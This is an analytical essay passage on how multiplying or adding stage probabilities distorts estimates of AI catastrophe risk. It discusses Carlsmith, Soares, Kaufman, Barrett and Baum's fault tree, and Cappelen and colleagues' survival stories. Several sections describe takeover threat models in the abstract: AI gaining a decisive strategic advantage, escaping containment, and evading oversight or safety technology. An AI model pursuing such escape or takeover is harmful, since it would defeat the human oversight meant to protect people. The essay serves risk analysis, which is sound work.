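The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities cannot itself be a mistake. If the total is wrong, either at least one of the inputs is wrong or the total covers only one route to the outcome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the new name was ambiguous, because it could mean either that dividing an event into stages is a fallacy or that people make certain errors when they do it. Others complained that critics could use the label to dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

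They had in mind Yudkowsky's criticism of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered the accusations one by one.

He had explained in a footnote to the original that his probabilities were already conditional. He had thought it fairly unlikely, for instance, that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a society able to do it would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had left out other routes because he saw only one that mattered. He put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect it from ice are toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for a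 low number, and before building the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman admitted two weaknesses. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and absorb what they would mean, and he thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter gave an example from Kaufman's model, which put the chance of a person being frozen and kept frozen successfully at only about 3%. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later problems less likely too. The model had some thirty probabilities, so Kaufman could hardly have traced every such effect.

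Kaufman's general defence of the method was that businesses use it every day. Suppose 40% of the visitors to a shop's website look at a product, 10% of those put it in the basket, and half of those pay. The shop then sells to 2% of its visitors, and Kaufman wrote that calculations like this do much better than guessing the 2% directly. The example shows that the arithmetic works when the inputs are good. But the shop can get its conditional figures by counting the people who reach each stage, while AI forecasters have to imagine that the earlier stages have happened, because nobody can count civilisations that have built AGI.

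Experienced forecasters also divide questions. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time" and that nobody thought the method inaccurate. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* describes superforecasters, the people with the best records, as starting a hard question by splitting it into parts. Splitting questions supports multiplying stages less than it seems to, because a forecaster can ask what is known and what depends on what, and then judge the question as a whole.

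A low answer may also be correct. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you. This requires several unconnected events, so anyone who refused to multiply their probabilities would be far too credulous. Carlsmith concluded that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which its author should try to capture. If one hidden factor drives several stages, the author should make it a premise. He suggested the premise "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner", together with the chance that Trump wins even if he isn't. The strong-or-weak model above includes a premise of this kind, and the strong candidate accounts for 10.6 of its 11 percentage points.

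### Evidence on whether decomposition helps

Experiments have tested multiplying quantities more thoroughly than multiplying probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as the area of the United States or the world's annual wheat harvest. Some people estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied.

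| Quantity | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, multiplied components |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| World wheat harvest | 46 times | 6.9 times |
| Area of the United States | 34 times | 1.7 times |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| US bank failures | 10 times | 20 times |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 times | 47 times |

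An error of 10 times means that the estimate was ten times too high or too low. The method improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities and made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. It failed on the immigration question because people were as unsure of each component as of the total, and because their errors were in the same direction. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor also warns in a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that multiplication is especially sensitive to such correlated errors.

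MacGregor and Armstrong thought a problem should be divided only if the total is hard to estimate directly, the components are easier to estimate, and the errors in the components are not all in the same direction. The probability of an AI catastrophe certainly meets the first condition. It probably does not meet the second, since judging whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals is hardly easier than judging whether AI will kill everyone. It probably fails the third too, because people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about the rest. If so, pessimists' totals will be too high and optimists' too low, and the method will widen disagreements instead of pushing every answer down.

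There is much less evidence on yes-or-no forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research which found that few studies had compared forecasts split into parts with forecasts made directly. Most of the successes in that review came from splitting a time series, such as sales figures, into its trend and other components, which is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of events. The post estimates that four forecasters could run a useful experiment in under six hours by making about seventy forecasts and splitting a random selection of them into parts.

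The closest thing to a test on AI risk came when superforecasters gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six stages. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. The superforecasters' median for all six together was 1%, about five times as high.

The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but taking medians can also produce one even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters judge two stages, and their answers are 40% and 90%, 90% and 40%, and 50% and 50%. Their totals are 36%, 36% and 25%, so the median total is 36%. But the median for each stage is 50%, and those medians multiply to 25%. A preference for middling probabilities can't explain most of the superforecasters' low total either. They were more worried than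 Carlsmith about the first three stages, and the largest reason for their low total was the 5% chance they gave to AI disempowering humanity after it had already done great damage.

### The charge in reverse

The same tricks can make a risk look large. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. An author who feels that 1% is overconfident and writes 5% instead gets 40%. At 10% each, the chance is 65%. Yudkowsky's three complaints all have counterparts here. The author has avoided extreme numbers, may have listed one route twice under different names, and may have treated routes as independent when the failure of one makes the failure of the others more likely.

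Kaufman gave an example of how easily such a list misleads. Someone might say there is a 50% chance that their country goes to war and, when asked separately, give a 50% chance each for war with Russia and war with China. Those answers are consistent only if any war would be against both countries. A person who wants war to look likely can treat the two wars as independent and announce a 75% chance of war.

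Writers on AI risk rarely write this sum out. They more often call the case for danger "disjunctive" and leave the reader to imagine a large total, as the Institute's 2011 draft did for an intelligence explosion. Without a number for each path, nobody can check whether the total is too high.

Soares saw that the two charges are connected. A catastrophe that needs six stages does not happen if any one of them fails, so a conjunctive argument for catastrophe is a disjunctive argument for survival. If each stage were a coin toss, catastrophe would have 1 chance in 64 and survival 63 in 64. Whichever outcome is described as needing every stage will look improbable. Carlsmith had restated his case in terms of survival, but Soares thought this did not help, because survival still needed only one stage to fail.

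Soares wanted to see a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might say 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own figures. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar objection, that Carlsmith's framing led readers to think about avoiding a catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which one is very unlikely.

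Comparing the two kinds of list is a useful check. A reader who accepts three stages for catastrophe, each at even odds, and Soares's three conditions for survival has given catastrophe 12.5% and survival 22.5%, although the two must add up to 100%. The missing 65% covers futures in which at least one stage of the catastrophe fails and so does at least one condition for survival. AI might come within twenty years, for instance, without anyone losing control of it. The reader then has to decide which list contains items that aren't necessary, which can't be settled by more multiplication.

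### The dispute over a 2025 book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the probability of such a catastrophe at 2.6%. He still considered that risk insanely high and wanted far more work on preventing it. He derived the figure from five ways humanity might escape.

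| Way of escaping | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

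Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each of his estimates assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. He agreed that Trump's first successes had made the later ones likely, but he did not think that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, would be close to certain to kill us all. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

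Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accused the reviewer of all three faults anyway. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought that saying "this is conditional" does not make it so. The reviewer had written of taking "the outside view" on each step, which means judging it by general experience instead of its details. Harms replied that someone deep in a chain of imagined events has no general experience to consult. Suppose a person estimates a 99% chance that humanity survives superintelligence in 2026, then the same for 2027, and so on for a century. The chance of extinction comes to 63%, although the person has learned nothing about AI. This is the fallacy in reverse, because adding stages would misleadingly raise the estimated risk, in line with Harms's own fears.

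The first fault could distort the total most in the second and third rows of the table. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, one likely reason is that the problem is hard, which would also make better methods less likely to succeed. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, raises the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. These figures are invented, but neither change looks drastic, and together they triple the risk.

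As other routes to disaster, Harms mentioned people who deliberately misuse an obedient AI, a single hostile system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of control in which humans are outcompeted without any attack. The reviewer had considered misuse and given it 8%. If that is separate from the 2.6%, the two add up to 10.6%. The 2.6% is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI is to end in disaster overall, though it may still be a fair estimate for misaligned AI alone.

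Harms was harshest about the shutdown, arguing that many things would have to go right for a near miss to save humanity. Harms quoted the reviewer's remark that five conditions, each 80% likely, all hold only about a third of the time. The reviewer had divided the catastrophe into stages but treated the rescue as a single event. Dividing the rescue instead would make catastrophe look more likely, even if nobody had learned anything new about how governments behave.

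But we can't tell from the charge of fallacy which figures are right. Bentham's Bulldog thought that training had made current AI models friendly, and that more of the same training had a good chance of working. Harms thought the models only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Someone who agrees with Bentham's Bulldog will get a low total however many stages the chain has.

### The early chains

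The three complaints apply unevenly to the estimates from before 2015. Salamon's chain is short, and its two figures for the danger are both 80%, so there is little sign that caution drove the numbers down. It is unclear whether the 40% for safeguards was conditional on the AI being dangerous. The Uncertain Future's developers had already identified a form of the first complaint when they listed the independence of their inputs as the model's first inaccuracy.

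Nielsen's factors were properly conditional, but the third complaint applies strongly to his upper limit of 90%. With six factors instead of three, the highest reasonable total would have fallen from 73% to 53%. The limit is also harder to defend for later factors than for the first. People who had built computers of human intelligence would have learned a great deal about how thought works, so an extreme answer to the next question might be reasonable.

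Kruel wrote the right formula but gave no numbers, so he did not choose middling ones himself. His readers still could, and nine premises at 80% each multiply to only 13%. The second complaint applies more to his list, because several of the premises were not necessary for a catastrophe.

Karnofsky's two main figures were both over 90%, so they were not middling either. Together they imply a chance of less than 1% that a theory of friendliness both matters and works, and the first complaint has some force against that product. If the theory did turn out to matter, the Institute would have been right about something Karnofsky considered very unlikely, and he would have had reason to trust its other judgments more. If he then raised the chance that the theory works from 10% to 30%, the product would triple to 3%. He might still have refused to raise it, because being right about the problem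 is only modest evidence that someone can solve it without running any experiments.

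## Models that combine "and" with "or"

When readers told Kruel in 2011 that the choice between "and" and "or" was a false one, a commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* gave a logical reason. A writer can express any yes-or-no claim that depends on simpler claims, such as "an intelligence explosion wipes out humanity", as a list of routes joined by "or", with the conditions of each route joined by "and". The writer can also express it as a list of requirements joined by "and", with the alternatives that meet each requirement joined by "or". Both versions are true in exactly the same circumstances, so calling a risk "disjunctive" or "conjunctive" does not show whether it is large or small.

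Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen either because an AI has harmful goals (H) and nobody can correct it in time (N), or because people misuse an obedient AI (M). In this invented example, the three are independent, with probabilities of 50% for H, 40% for N and 10% for M.

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (H and N) or M | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 | 28% |
| (H or M) and (N or M) | 0.55 × 0.509 | 28% |

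H and N occur together 20% of the time, so in the "or" version, the catastrophe is avoided only if that route fails (80%) and nobody misuses an AI (90%).

The "and" version takes more care because M appears in both requirements and can meet them both at once. The chance of H or M is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, and the chance of N or M by itself is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46%. Multiplying these gives 25.3%, which is too low. Among the cases where H or M is true, M is true in 18.2% (0.1 ÷ 0.55). In the other 81.8%, N must also be true, which has a 40% chance. The second factor should therefore be 0.182 + 0.818 × 0.4, or 50.9%, instead of 46%.

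Another reader advised Kruel to convert an argument into the "and" version to see how conjunctive it really was. Doing so would reveal shared assumptions but not measure the risk. If misuse were 90% likely instead of 10%, both versions would keep the same structure, but the probability of catastrophe would be 92%.

The "or" version lists the smallest combinations of causes that are enough for a disaster, here H with N, and M alone. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes finding them and calculating probabilities as two uses of a fault tree. The "and" version lists ways to prevent the disaster, which cannot happen if every alternative in one of the brackets is false. For example, preventing both harmful goals and misuse would be enough, even if nobody could correct an AI.

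### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Tony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had already modeled accidental nuclear war when they drew a fault tree for AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents the tree, whose structure they took from published work on the subject, especially Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Soares were among those who commented on a draft of the paper.

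A fault tree starts with the disaster, called the top event, and works down through its causes. Here the top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that developed through repeated self-improvement. Below it, an "and" gate joins two branches: the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination, and it then acts unsafely. Each branch has three conditions, and a catastrophe requires all six.

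| Branch | Condition | How it might turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | People may be unable to build even human-level AI |
| Advantage | Someone builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself | Review boards stop dangerous projects |
| Advantage | Containment fails | Designers confine the AI, or other AIs restrain it |
| Unsafe action | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Designers prove before launch that its goals will stay safe |
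| Unsafe action | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may become cooperative |
| Unsafe action | Nothing deters the AI | It expects to lose more than it gains by attacking |

The tree represents each safeguard by its failure, such as "containment fails". Adding a safeguard usually adds an item under an "and" gate, which lowers the risk. The ways a safeguard can fail go under an "or" gate, and each one raises the risk. Barrett and Baum list five ways that giving an AI safe goals can fail: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. If each has a 10% chance, given that the ones before it have not happened, the total chance of failure is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if only the theory is considered.

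The tree also includes the Institute's claim that many paths lead to an intelligence explosion. Under "someone builds a seed AI", an "or" gate joins brain emulation, AI of a new design and any other kind. New designs include AGI, AI based partly on the brain, and a program that is good at AI research but little else. Emulation has its own "and" gate, because researchers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model.

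However, all these paths belong to only one of the six conditions, and how soon one of them succeeds can affect the other conditions. Barrett and Baum note that a seed AI built earlier might improve itself more slowly and so be easier to contain, but building it earlier would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

### Gates that could be either

Barrett and Baum describe their containment gate in two incompatible ways. Its two parts are limits on the AI's self-improvement and measures that restrain the AI once it is superintelligent. They write that containment fails if either part fails, but then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent and nobody containing it, which requires both parts to fail. If each part has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time with "or" and 25% with "and", so the choice changes the total risk threefold. "And"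 fits their definition better, because they count containment as successful whenever the AI does not gain a decisive advantage.

Elsewhere they leave the question open on purpose, with gates labeled "AND/OR?". One of these gates covers four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to further training, and anything else. One measure might be enough, since people could still adjust the goals of an AI that remains open to training, or the AI might need them all, since safe goals are of little use if they change.

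Suppose each of four measures has an independent 50% chance of failing. Safety before launch then fails 6% of the time if all four must fail (an "and" gate), and 94% of the time if one failure is enough (an "or" gate). Two people could therefore agree on every measure's chance of failing and still disagree widely about the risk. To reach 94% with an "and" gate, each measure's chance of failing would have to rise from 50% to over 98%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each kind of gate a probability. If the two gates were equally likely, the overall chance of failure would be 50%.

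Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities. Every item in their model is either true or false, because they thought estimating the probabilities properly would take much more research. A reader who gave all six main conditions even odds would get 1.6%, the same as Silver's six stages for Trump, so drawing a tree does not prevent the multiple-stage fallacy. The tree also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve self-improving AI.

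They did add decisions that could change the probabilities, including review boards, more safety research and ways of enhancing human abilities. One decision can affect several conditions, sometimes for the worse. For example, enhanced people might keep up with an AI that improves slowly, but they might also build an unsafe one.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the model to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed on questions including whether people could give an AI values they would approve of, and whether an AI might develop such values by itself. In a first quantitative analysis, Baum and colleagues found that differences between experts could have a large effect on the estimated risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that researchers' scenarios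 have become more sophisticated, but methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list ways humanity could survive instead of stages leading to disaster. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

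- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Each story has to hold for the next few thousand years, the period the three philosophers consider. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, nearly dies out, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices, but not if AI merely takes political control.

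They find a serious difficulty with every story. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could threaten us. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by continuing to develop AI. An AI's goals are likely to conflict with ours because resources are scarce and because people plan to control it. Oversight would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful.

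One success is enough for survival, so destruction requires four failures:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

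| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in the survival stories. For example, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of saving us in the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%.

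Two survival stories with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of survival. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 53% chance gets a P(doom) of 4.9% (0.47⁴), and at 69% each it falls below 1%. The claim of "at least 5%" therefore depends on the difficulties being serious enough to keep the stories' chances at about 50% or lower, and the multiplication adds no support for that.

The table shows how quickly modest differences compound. The pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The three philosophers mistakenly apply that ratio to survival, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely as the pessimist does (99.99% against 34%). For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, the probability of destruction ranges from 32% (0.75⁴) to 81%. The philosophers put the lower figure at 24%, which would be correct for five failures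 instead of four.

### When safeguards fail together

The formula is correct for dependent safeguards only if the estimator judges each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Like the moderate optimist, this person gives each story a 50% chance when considering it alone, but their P(doom) is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%, not 6.25%. If several safeguards have already failed, the pessimist is probably right, and the remaining ones will probably fail too. Ignoring such a connection usually makes the risk look too small, as it does with stages to a catastrophe.

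One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city, so nobody is frightened enough to demand a ban. In 2040 a stronger AI evades the technology and destroys humanity. Suppose the technology lowers the chance of a ban from 40% to 20%. The chance of no ban then rises from 60% to 80%, so the technology reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance of destruction without a ban by more than a quarter. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should work on turning accidents into support for one, though they acknowledge that preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do.

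Humanity might also survive in ways outside the four stories, such as hostile AIs keeping one another in check, people merging with AI, or repeated good luck. Cappelen and colleagues treat some of these as special cases of alignment or oversight, and leave it to readers to add a category for others. Each added story lowers P(doom). If each has a 20% chance of coming true, four stories leave a risk of 41%, and ten leave 11%. A reader who keeps adding unlikely stories can therefore become quite confident that humanity will survive without finding a single story that will probably come true.

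### Which outcome needs everything to go its way

Rewording a claim does not change its probability, but "one safeguard is enough" and "every safeguard is necessary" are different claims. The table applies both to four independent safeguards.

| Chance that each safeguard works | P(doom) if one is enough | P(doom) if all four are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
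| 90% | 0.01% | 34% |

Multiplying probabilities can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely, if catastrophe requires every stage to occur, or likely, if survival does. *AI Survival Stories* is unusual in arguing that the risk is high while using the first structure, in which catastrophe requires every escape to fail. Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure but gave most of the escapes higher chances, and got a risk of 2.6%.

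Carlsmith and Soares had already taken opposite sides of this dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave six premises that must all be true by 2070, with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Lower and higher inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) put the risk above 90% because many things must go right for humanity to survive. Researchers must solve the technical problem in time, the organization that builds AGI must recognize and use the solution, and the rest of the world must let it. Soares gave no probabilities for these conditions and accepted that they are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others. One commenter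 objected that Soares had assumed a rogue AI would defeat humanity. Both models combine "and" with "or" because they allow for exceptions. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, and Soares thought humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by developing brain emulation before AGI.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that includes answers from reviewers of his report. The median of their overall risk estimates was 9.15%, and a curve fitted to the answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. The model has no overall estimate for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to break the problem down into Carlsmith's premises.
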